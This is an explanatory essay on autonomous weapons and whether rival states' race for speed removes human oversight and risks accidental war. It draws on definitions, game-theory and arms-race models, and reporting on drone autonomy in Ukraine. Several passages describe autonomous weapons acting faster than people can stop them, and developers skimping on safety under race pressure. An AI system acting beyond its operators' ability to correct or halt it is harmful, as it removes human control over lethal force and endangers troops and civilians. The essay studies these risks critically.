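# Arms races in autonomous weapons and the loss of human oversight at machine speed

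## What autonomous weapons are and what the argument says

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Several armed forces are developing such weapons, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that drones of this kind have already killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine. People object to these weapons on various grounds, one of which is the risk of war between states. According to this argument, rival states will compete to build weapons that act faster than people can supervise. When two sides' weapons meet, they will react to each other in ways that neither side foresaw, and a clash that nobody ordered could become a war before anyone can stop it.

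The argument is much more plausible for some weapons than for others, and "autonomous weapon" has no internationally agreed definition.

### The definition and its edges

Much of the debate uses wording from the US Department of Defense. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive drops the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the department defines an operator as a person.

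A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may by itself search for possible targets, track and rank them, time the shot and steer to the target. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, because the pilot chose the aircraft. The distinction depends on who selects the target, so even a fairly simple machine can be autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, circles over a wide area, looks for enemy radars and dives on one it finds, without an operator choosing which radar to hit.

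Ship-mounted guns that fire on incoming missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, are an awkward case. Navies have relied on them for decades, and by the letter of the definition they qualify: the crew switches the gun on, and the gun picks out and shoots at missiles without asking. The Department of Defense does count such defences as autonomous, but it treats them separately. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A supervised system that protects a crewed ship or a staffed base does not, provided it fires at objects and exists to stop attacks that come too quickly or in too great numbers. These guns differ from the weapons at the centre of the argument mainly in their job. They guard one place, they shoot at munitions and vehicles, and a crew watches them. A drone that roams over enemy territory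 looking for something to destroy has none of those limits. (The department leaves mines and cyber weapons out of the directive altogether, although a mine also goes off with no operator involved.)

Outside these defences, the line is still hard to draw, partly because an attack is a sequence of steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how US engineers gradually combined automation across all of these steps, until some munitions could complete an attack on their own after launch (CNAS, 2021).

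It can also be hard to say what counts as a "group" of targets. Under the directive, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and let a semi-autonomous weapon do the rest, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for single tanks in the area, it is no longer clear whether an operator or the drones selected them.

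The same machine can count as an autonomous weapon or not, depending on its orders. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission while an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator makes the final decision to attack. An enemy who watches the drone approach cannot tell which rule its owner follows. Outside analysts have had similar difficulty after the fact. Some concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had autonomously attacked retreating forces in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes.

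The American wording may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The paper argues that the update will matter only if it revises the definition. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

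### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes what the person does. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, explains them in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), using household machines as well as weapons as examples. His writing comes up throughout this debate.

With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. A thermostat would work this way if it sent its owner a message and left the heating off until she replied. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, works this way in its semi-autonomous mode, in which an operator authorises each shot.

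With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. The thermostat now turns the heating on by itself, while its owner watches on her phone and can overrule it. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode works the same way. Once the crew has brought it to "ready", it fires at whatever it classifies as a threat, and the crew's job is to stop it if something goes wrong.

With a human out of the loop, no person can observe and stop the machine in time. The thermostat's owner has gone out without her phone and will learn what it did when she gets home. The Harpy is in this category because its operators choose when and where to launch it but cannot control which radar it then attacks.

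The two sets of terms overlap only roughly. The Pentagon calls a weapon with a human in the loop semi-autonomous. It calls both weapons with a human on the loop and weapons with a human out of the loop autonomous, though many people reserve "fully autonomous" for the second kind. A switch can also move a single system, such as the Patriot, from one degree of human control to another.

Whether a supervisor is really on the loop depends on having time to intervene as much as on having the equipment. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. If the car is moving slowly and the passenger is paying attention, the brake adds real safety. At highway speed in dense traffic, the wheel gives a distracted passenger only "the illusion of control". Similarly, a weapon with a stop button and a trained supervisor may do its damage before the supervisor understands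 what is happening. The human is then out of the loop, even if the manual describes the arrangement differently.

### The argument in five claims

The argument uses four more terms. Machine speed is a pace of sensing, deciding and acting too fast for a person to take part in each decision. It is also a concern with software that proposes targets for people to approve. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. An arms race is a build-up in which each side arms in response to the other. Escalation is a move from peace to fighting, or from one level of violence to a higher one. Crisis instability is a condition in which each side in a crisis gains by striking first or quickly. If two fleets face each other and whichever fires first will probably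 sink the other, both commanders have a reason to shoot even though neither wants a war.

With these terms, the argument comes down to five claims.

1. Rivalry rewards speed. If one side's weapons react faster, the other side risks losing every encounter until it speeds up as well, and the slowest part of a weapon system is often the person in it.
2. Speed removes human intervention. Past a certain pace, a supervisor cannot notice a mistake, understand it and halt the weapon before the harm is done.
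3. Opposing systems interact unpredictably. Each side keeps its software secret, so nobody can test the two together beforehand, and the first real trial takes place during a confrontation.
4. A clash can grow into war. Losses that no leader ordered may look deliberate to the other side, whose leaders (or whose weapons) then respond in kind.
5. Restraint agreed early is therefore justified. States should settle on limits, perhaps a ban, before these weapons are common and armed forces have come to depend on them.

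Each of these claims can hold or fail separately. The first could be wrong about motive. Some of the pressure towards autonomy in Ukraine comes from jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and a drone built to survive jamming need not be especially fast. The second could hold for single shots but not for larger decisions, since a crew may be unable to stop one missile and still have hours to decide whether to send more ships. The unpredictable interactions in the third claim might mostly end in wrecked drones. Leaders who have lost only machines may find it easier to stop than leaders who have lost soldiers, which would weaken the fourth claim.

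Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each of the next three a 70 per cent chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so someone can find each step likely and still think the full chain improbable. Even so, a one-in-four chance that a new route to accidental war exists would be a serious matter for any defence ministry.

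Unlike the first four claims, the fifth is a recommendation. Even if the first four are true, early restraint could be a mistake if states would cheat on an agreement or could not check that others were keeping it. Restraint could also be right if some of the earlier claims are wrong. A malfunctioning weapon that nobody can stop endangers its owner's troops even when no enemy system is involved, and that alone might justify some limits.

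The better-known objections to autonomous weapons are legal and moral. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires a human intention behind a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably will probably escape prosecution. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that a machine computes but cannot judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing or planting a bomb. The argument from speed would hold even if both objections were fully answered, because weapons that hit only lawful targets, with a commander answerable for every shot, could still draw two states into a war that neither wanted. It may even apply best where the objection from judgment is weakest. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where the forces of rival powers meet.

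### Where the argument came from

The five claims were made at different times. The best-known early statement is the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires that July. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, and the total has since passed 34,000. The signatories gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit preset criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. They warned that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. They asked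 for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", wording that would still allow defences like the ship-mounted guns.

The arms race that the letter's signatories feared was mostly about numbers of weapons. They argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap, every significant power would mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would soon have them too. The signatories did not mention speed or what happens when two autonomous systems meet. The letter is a source for the argument's first claim, though in a rather different form, and for its fifth, but the claims in between came from other sources.

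Much of the argument came from Scharre's 2016 report for defence officials. He put the legal and moral questions aside, assumed that the weapons could obey the laws of war at least in some settings, and asked whether anyone could use them safely. His answer depended on how much harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. He also compared opposing weapons to the trading programs that take part in flash crashes, when share prices plunge within minutes. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange, he noted, but no similar authority can halt a war. At the time he could still write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". In 2017 Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, extended the argument from accidents to strategy. In "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability", published in the journal *Survival*, they argued that such weapons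 would feed an arms race and make crises less stable, and they favoured limits agreed in advance.

A "flash war" is fighting that autonomous systems start or widen by reacting to each other before people can intervene. The name is a play on "flash crash", and it is uncertain who used it first. It was in use by 2018, when Scharre's *Army of None* was published. That book, written for general readers, has a part called "Flash War" that opens with a chapter on "An Arms Race in Speed". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, Scharre asked whether weapons could come to interact so fast that the fighting escalates in ways people struggle to control.

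## Why rival states hand more decisions to machines

The claim that rivalry rewards speed builds on the older idea of the security dilemma. Under the usual definition, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave in 1978, the steps one state takes for its own safety often make other states less safe. This can happen even when neither side is aggressive. A country that buys more air defences because it fears air raids also weakens its neighbour's ability to hit back. The neighbour cannot be sure what the defences are for, so it has a reason to buy more missiles.

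Making a rival less safe may deter an attack, but the rival's response can do harm. Both sides may spend heavily without gaining an advantage, or they may change warfare in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared what France was developing, and the result was more suffering on both sides without much advantage to either. Scharre worries that competition for speed will end similarly. He thinks people and machines make the best decisions together, but armies may remove the people to keep pace with each other, leaving all of them with less control over their wars than if none had done so.

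### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting, described this kind of mutual arming with two equations, which he tested on military spending before the First World War:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. k measures how strongly the first state reacts to the second state's arms, and l measures how strongly the second reacts to the first's. a and b measure how much each state's own arms burden it, mainly through their cost. g and h stand for motives to arm that don't depend on the other state's arms, such as an old grievance or a wish for territory. They can be negative if the two states are on good terms.

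According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Lewis F Richardson*, there is some evidence that models of this type describe the military spending of India and Pakistan well.

If the second state adds one unit of arms, the first eventually adds k/a units in reply. The second state then adds l/b units for each of those, which makes kl/ab units. The build-up settles if kl is smaller than ab, because each round of increases is then smaller than the one before. If kl is larger than ab, each round is larger and the build-up keeps growing.

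Suppose k and l are both 1, a and b are both 2, and g and h are both 10, with time in years. Then ab, which is 4, is greater than kl, which is 1, so the build-up should settle. It settles when each state has 10 units of arms, because the rate of change is then 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. If both states start with nothing, each has 6.3 units after one year and 9.5 after three, and neither passes 10.

If we swap the first two pairs of numbers and keep the grievances the same, k and l become 2 while a and b become 1, so kl is now 4 and ab is 1. Starting from nothing, each state has 17 units after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three. No real budget could keep up this growth for long, so something outside the equations, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or a war, has to end the race.

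Richardson used x and y for quantities of arms, but they could also stand for the share of attack decisions that each state leaves to machines. That share cannot go above 100 per cent, so a runaway ends when no people are left in the decision. The burden also changes. Leaving a decision to software costs little, so armies hold back mostly because they fear losing control of their own weapons. If commanders come to trust the software, a and b fall, and a stable situation can become a runaway even though neither side reacts to the other more strongly than before.

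In the equations, each state reacts to the arms its rival already has, without considering what the rival will do next or whether holding back might persuade the rival to hold back too.

### The choice as a game

In a simple game theory model, two rival states must each decide whether to keep human approval for every attack or delegate the decision to machines. If both keep approval, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one delegates, it gets 4 because its weapons react faster, and the slower state gets 0. If both delegate, neither has a speed advantage and both have less control, so each gets 2. These numbers are only illustrative.

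Delegating also brings a risk of accidents, which lowers the payoff of any state that delegates by c, the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − c |
| **A delegates** | 4 − c, 0 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If c is below 1, each state does better by delegating, whatever the other does. If B keeps human approval, A gets more than 3 by delegating, compared with 3 by keeping approval too. If B delegates, A gets more than 1 by delegating and nothing by keeping approval. The same is true for B, so both delegate and each gets 2 − c, although each would have got 3 if both had kept approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill alone does not solve it, because even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would do better by delegating.

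If c is between 1 and 2, there are two stable outcomes. Either both states keep human approval or both delegate. With c = 1.5, a state that switches to delegation while the other keeps approval lowers its payoff from 3 to 2.5. If both delegate, a state that returns to human approval alone lowers its payoff from 0.5 to 0. The same two states, with the same weapons and interests, could end up in either outcome.

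If c is above 2, a state does better to keep human approval whatever its rival does. Even if it faces fully autonomous weapons, it would rather be slow than risk its own machines going wrong.

Beliefs about the rival matter most in the middle range of c. If A thinks B will delegate with probability p, keeping approval gives A an average of 3(1 − p) and delegating gives it 4 − 2p − c, so delegating is better when p is greater than c − 1. When c is 1.2, A does better by delegating if it puts the chance that B will delegate above 20 per cent. When c is 1.8, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. A government that thinks accidents are fairly unlikely therefore needs only weak evidence about its rival before it removes its own people from the decision, and such evidence is easy to find in a tense relationship.

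If the two states also disagree about the harm from accidents, the less cautious one can in effect decide for both. Suppose A estimates the harm at 0.5 and B estimates it at 1.5. A delegates whatever B does. B would keep human approval if A were equally cautious, but it knows that A will delegate. B then gets a payoff of 0.5 by delegating, rather than 0 by keeping approval, so it delegates too.

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described much the same predicament at a *Washington Post* event in March 2016. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said, as the Daily Herald reported. He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to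 decide how best to compete. He thought authoritarian governments might find such weapons attractive because they would leave the power to act with a handful of leaders. The table omits this benefit of delegation for a ruler who distrusts his own officers.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, present Work's remarks as a statement that the race for speed will inexorably lead to the delegation of lethal authority, but he was less certain. He said that the Pentagon spent a lot of time thinking about the problem and had not fully figured it out. Two months later, at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he was still asking how the United States would respond if a rival's "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad," than mixed American teams of people and machines.

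Two of the game's assumptions are questionable. One is that an accident harms only the state whose weapon caused it, although an accident that started a war would hurt both sides. If each state's delegation also lowers its rival's payoff by 1, neither state's best choice changes, because neither controls what the other decides. But with c at 0.5, the payoff when both delegate falls from 1.5 each to 0.5 each. States that consider only their own risks will therefore delegate more than is good for the two of them together.

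The other assumption has the opposite effect. The payoffs of 4 and 0 mean that the faster side gains a great deal, which is plausible for missile defence or a fight between drones but much less so for a blockade that lasts for weeks. If delegating alone brought 3 instead of 4, a state that expected its rival to keep human approval would gain nothing by delegating, even if accidents never happened.

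### How long a lead would last

How quickly a rival can catch up also matters. Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomy will spread easily because it is mostly software, which is "effortlessly copied" and easy to steal through a computer network. A state can also take much of what it needs for autonomous weapons from civilian industry, whereas nuclear weapons require uranium, centrifuges and a large secret programme. For example, the laser sensors in self-driving cars had recently fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. By Altmann and Sauer's count, the number of countries developing armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and they thought any of these could build an autonomous weapon of some military value. They wrote that it was already possible to convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire on its own at whatever matched a simple pattern.

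Altmann and Sauer conclude that if one leading state deploys such weapons, others will very probably follow. This is convincing for crude weapons but less so for advanced ones. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that sensors and munitions largely determine what a weapon can do, and a state that steals the software for a stealthy aircraft still needs the aircraft. Arbel and Tokson (2026) find a similar contrast across technologies in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own only four months later. But leading countries have kept their advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, because it depends on factories and skills that rivals cannot download.

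Rapid copying makes other states more likely to follow one that delegates, but it also gives a far-sighted state less reason to delegate first. Suppose that A delegates while B keeps human approval, and that B copies the technology after a fraction s of the period they both care about. A gets 4 − c until then and 2 − c afterwards, which averages 2 + 2s − c. This is more than the 3 it would have had under mutual restraint only if s is greater than (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.5, A's lead has to last for more than three quarters of the period. Defence ministries, however, often plan as though their lead will last.

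### Cutting corners on safety

So far the accident cost c has been fixed, but it depends on how thoroughly states test their weapons before using them, and a race gives them a reason to test less. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this incentive with several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, so a winner that chose 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

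The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leading team can add precautions until the other team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The leader's safety level at that limit equals its advantage in capability divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

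The teams are safer when they know less about each other's capability and their own. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, teams that discover they are nearly level abandon almost all their precautions. The gap between the teams averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages two thirds. Openness between rivals may therefore fail to calm a race, although openness about safety measures rather than capability might have a different effect. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding more teams can increase the danger.

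*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this model in warning that a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people could lead developers to loosen restraints. The model fits weapons less well because it assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. An army whose drones arrive a year late can still use them, and can learn from the other side's accidents. That should make armies less willing to take risks than the teams in the model.

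Still, armed forces do skip tests. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous condition that can occur during descent. The condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign competitor seems to have been involved. Rivalry would therefore add to pressure that already exists inside military bureaucracies, and an agreement between rivals would remove only part of that pressure.

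Some officials now openly defend haste. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people want. In terms of the game, Hegseth judges that c is smaller than the loss from being slow. He may be right about some systems, but measuring c usually requires testing them, which causes the delay he wants to avoid.

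Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars may push governments to deploy AI systems before making them safe. They call this plausible but highly conditional, partly because armies at war also want weapons that behave predictably.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that "AI arms race" is the wrong label for all this, though many people use it. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. He also applied a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, which may reach 20 or 25.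 Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, which is far too little to count as an arms race.

That figure is now old. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request for $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million, although Task & Purpose notes that the new figure combines all of the department's unmanned programmes. The total defence request was 42 per cent larger than the current budget, well above Wallace's threshold. But it was only a request from one state, and Wallace's definition requires at least two states to speed up together because of each other.

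A related view is that armed forces are simply modernising. Altmann and Sauer, who do fear an arms race, still call the development of these weapons "evolutionary", since armies have long been replacing people with machines in dull and dangerous jobs. If armies are only modernising, then k and l in Richardson's equations are close to zero and the growth in automation comes from g and h. Each state automates at its own pace and would do so even without a rival. In a race, k and l are large. The difference matters for policy, because a promise of restraint from one side slows the other only if the other was reacting to it. It matters less for the danger of a clash, since two armies that automated for domestic reasons could still meet in a crisis.

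The data on how each side responds to the other are too poor to show which description is right. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing capacity and business adoption as possible measures, and notes that choosing carefully among them can support almost any story. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people connected with the United States constructed almost the whole story of such a race. Their evidence concerns the most advanced general AI, so even if they are right, China could still be competing hard in drones.

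A mistaken belief in a race can also help start one. Arbel and Tokson argue that when leaders announce a race and spend accordingly, the other side sees this as preparation for dominance and speeds up, which seems to confirm the first side's belief. They add that leaders under such pressure will probably delegate too much to AI systems for speed. In the delegation game, the announcement raises each side's estimate of p, and in the middle range that is enough to move two cautious states from mutual restraint to mutual delegation. Scharre reached a similar conclusion and advised governments to avoid talk of an AI arms race because it encourages others to cut corners.

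Scharre thought that armed forces could enter a dangerous arms race in speed, whatever happened to their budgets. He was using "arms race" as biologists do, for the way predators and prey evolve against each other, each getting faster without gaining on the other.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Even a real arms race might not end in war. Sceptics can point to the Cold War, when two superpowers armed against each other for four decades without fighting directly. Most researchers who have tested the link have compared how often disputes between states became wars, depending on whether an arms race came first.

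| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 (99 disputes) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 (86 disputes) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 (257 disputes) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's result was so stark that it drew immediate suspicion. Other researchers could not reproduce his measure of arms races, which may also have counted cases where only one side was arming. Many of his wars came from the two world wars, which he split into pairs of countries and so counted several times. Paul Diehl corrected for these problems and found no clear relationship. But he had only 13 arms races left, and one more war would have raised the share that ended in war from 23 to 31 per cent, so his result is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

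Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, applied earlier researchers' measures of arms races to a common set of questions to try to resolve the disagreement. In the larger sample shown in the table, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, a difference too large to be due to chance. The fairest summary of this research is probably that an arms race is a warning sign, though roughly three quarters of the disputes that followed one did not become wars.

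An arms race can be a warning sign of war without causing it. States arm against each other because they already have a dispute, and that dispute may later lead to war. *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, an essay published by the History News Network, argues that political conflicts cause wars and also drive arms races. Simple comparisons like those in the table cannot rule this out. Even pairs of states with equally bitter disputes may differ in how soon they expect to fight, and a government that expects a war next year will buy weapons now.

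Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, used data on 161 countries over 75 years to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent features such as a hostile neighbour. They also allowed for worldwide trends and for conflict already under way. Higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the following two or three years. A 12 per cent increase in spending was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Since countries were in some kind of conflict 26 per cent of the time, that is a drop of only about half a percentage point.

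Governments that expect a war tend to spend more on their militaries beforehand, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro found no short-run increase in the risk of war despite this likely bias, which makes their result more persuasive.

Most of the conflicts in their data, however, were civil wars, and the long-run fall came from those. When they compared countries, they found no discernible effect on wars between states. They then looked at the combined spending of pairs of countries and again found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. They found a fall only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country backing the other's enemies. For democracies, the same 12 per cent rise in spending went with a 3.6 per cent fall in the long-run likelihood of conflict, while for autocracies it went with a 0.84 per cent rise.

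Their work is good evidence against the idea that military spending in general makes war more likely. It is weaker evidence about arms races, because a country's spending can rise without any rival responding. It is weaker still about autonomous weapons, because an army can buy a drone that waits for human approval and later remove that requirement with a software change, at almost no cost. Two rivals that both require human approval could both stop requiring it in this way without any change in their military budgets.

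## How much autonomy armed forces have fielded by late 2026

By late 2026, drones that find their own way and steer themselves into a target are common in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Weapons that choose the target themselves are rare, and most are still on trial. The evidence is best for this war, because both sides lose drones every day and take apart the ones they recover. Osborne reports in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* that Ukrainian defence officials credit drones with hitting more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, people chose nearly all of those targets.

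### Navigation and final guidance

Most drones work out their position from satellite signals, which both Russia and Ukraine jam or fake. Ukraine's long-range drones can use a camera instead, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Software compares the roads, rivers and contours below with satellite images stored on board, and the best match gives the drone's position. Russia uses the method too. Ukrainian specialists found terrain images on a Russian drone's computer, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. The method takes little away from human control, since people still choose the destination before launch. Cruise missiles have matched the ground against stored maps for decades.

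Final guidance matters more, because it covers the moments just before impact. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it by hand towards a car that an employee was driving. He selected the car, and when a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick. The drone then followed the car by itself. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the system, which takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a plausible speed for such a drone, it covers that distance in about 18 seconds.

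Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes one, a light attack drone called the Tyuvik, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Its developers announced serial production in May 2025 and say it strikes by itself once an operator has determined the target. NPR's reporter watched the Ukrainian drone fly, but this account of the Tyuvik comes from its manufacturer.

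This kind of guidance has spread quickly in Ukraine. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on small quadcopters to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. Ukrainian industry builds millions of the small drones and tens of thousands of the larger ones each year, though it is unclear how many have the software. All of these weapons are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because an operator picks the target.

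### Jamming and speed

Radio jamming is the main reason for this spread. The pilot of a small drone sees through its camera and steers it over a radio link, and a jammer can block that link with noise. The link is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low behind hills or buildings and comes close to whatever the jammers protect. If the software has already locked on to the target, the attack can continue without the pilot. An analyst with one of Ukraine's drone regiments told 24 Канал, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), that Ukrainian drones can now complete a mission after jamming cuts off their operator.

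A gunner facing a fast attack drone may not have time to aim, even though, unlike a jammed drone pilot, he still controls his weapon. Russia has begun to use jet-powered versions of the Shahed, its long-range attack drone. These can cut a mobile gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. At 600 kilometres an hour, the top speed that Ukrainian manufacturers expect of the jet drones, a drone flies one kilometre in six seconds.

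The two pressures also have different remedies. An army can answer jamming with a better link and keep its pilots in control. The Strategist, a site run by an Australian think tank, reports that Russia was the first to deploy, on a large scale, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. After losing access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026, Russia also put more effort into mesh networks, in which drones relay the signal to one another. Neither remedy gives a gunner more time to react. In the delegation game, a state that solved its jamming problem would have one less reason to delegate, but it would still have to worry about a faster rival.

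Armies also want autonomy because they are short of people. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian developer with the call sign Walrus says that one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once.

Even so, jamming can cause the same loss of human oversight that is attributed to speed. Once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone back, however slowly it flies. An army that expects to lose the link every time may leave out the radio altogether.

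### Recognising and choosing targets

Target recognition software compares camera images with patterns learned from earlier footage and scores how closely each object resembles, say, a tank. The same software can aid a pilot, who sees the result and decides whether to attack, or it can choose the target itself, if the drone attacks whenever the score passes a threshold.

Ukraine's Khartiia brigade has described the Bumblebee, a drone system from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the software helps pick out a target, locks on and guides the drone to impact. The drone can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. There is no public information on how often the brigade flies it without a pilot.

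Nobody has published good figures on how reliable such software is. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian equipment with over 80 per cent certainty. But he was showing selected images on a laptop, and the certainty a program reports may differ from how often it is right. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that human pilots could see. Snow and deliberate disguise can cause the software to make mistakes. After Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on its air bases, Russia put tyres and fresh paint on parked aircraft, apparently to make them look less like the images in a drone's memory.

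The Washington think tank CSIS judges in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but did find enough computing power to run recognition software. Observers have also seen V2Us fly in jammed areas and pick out targets on their own.

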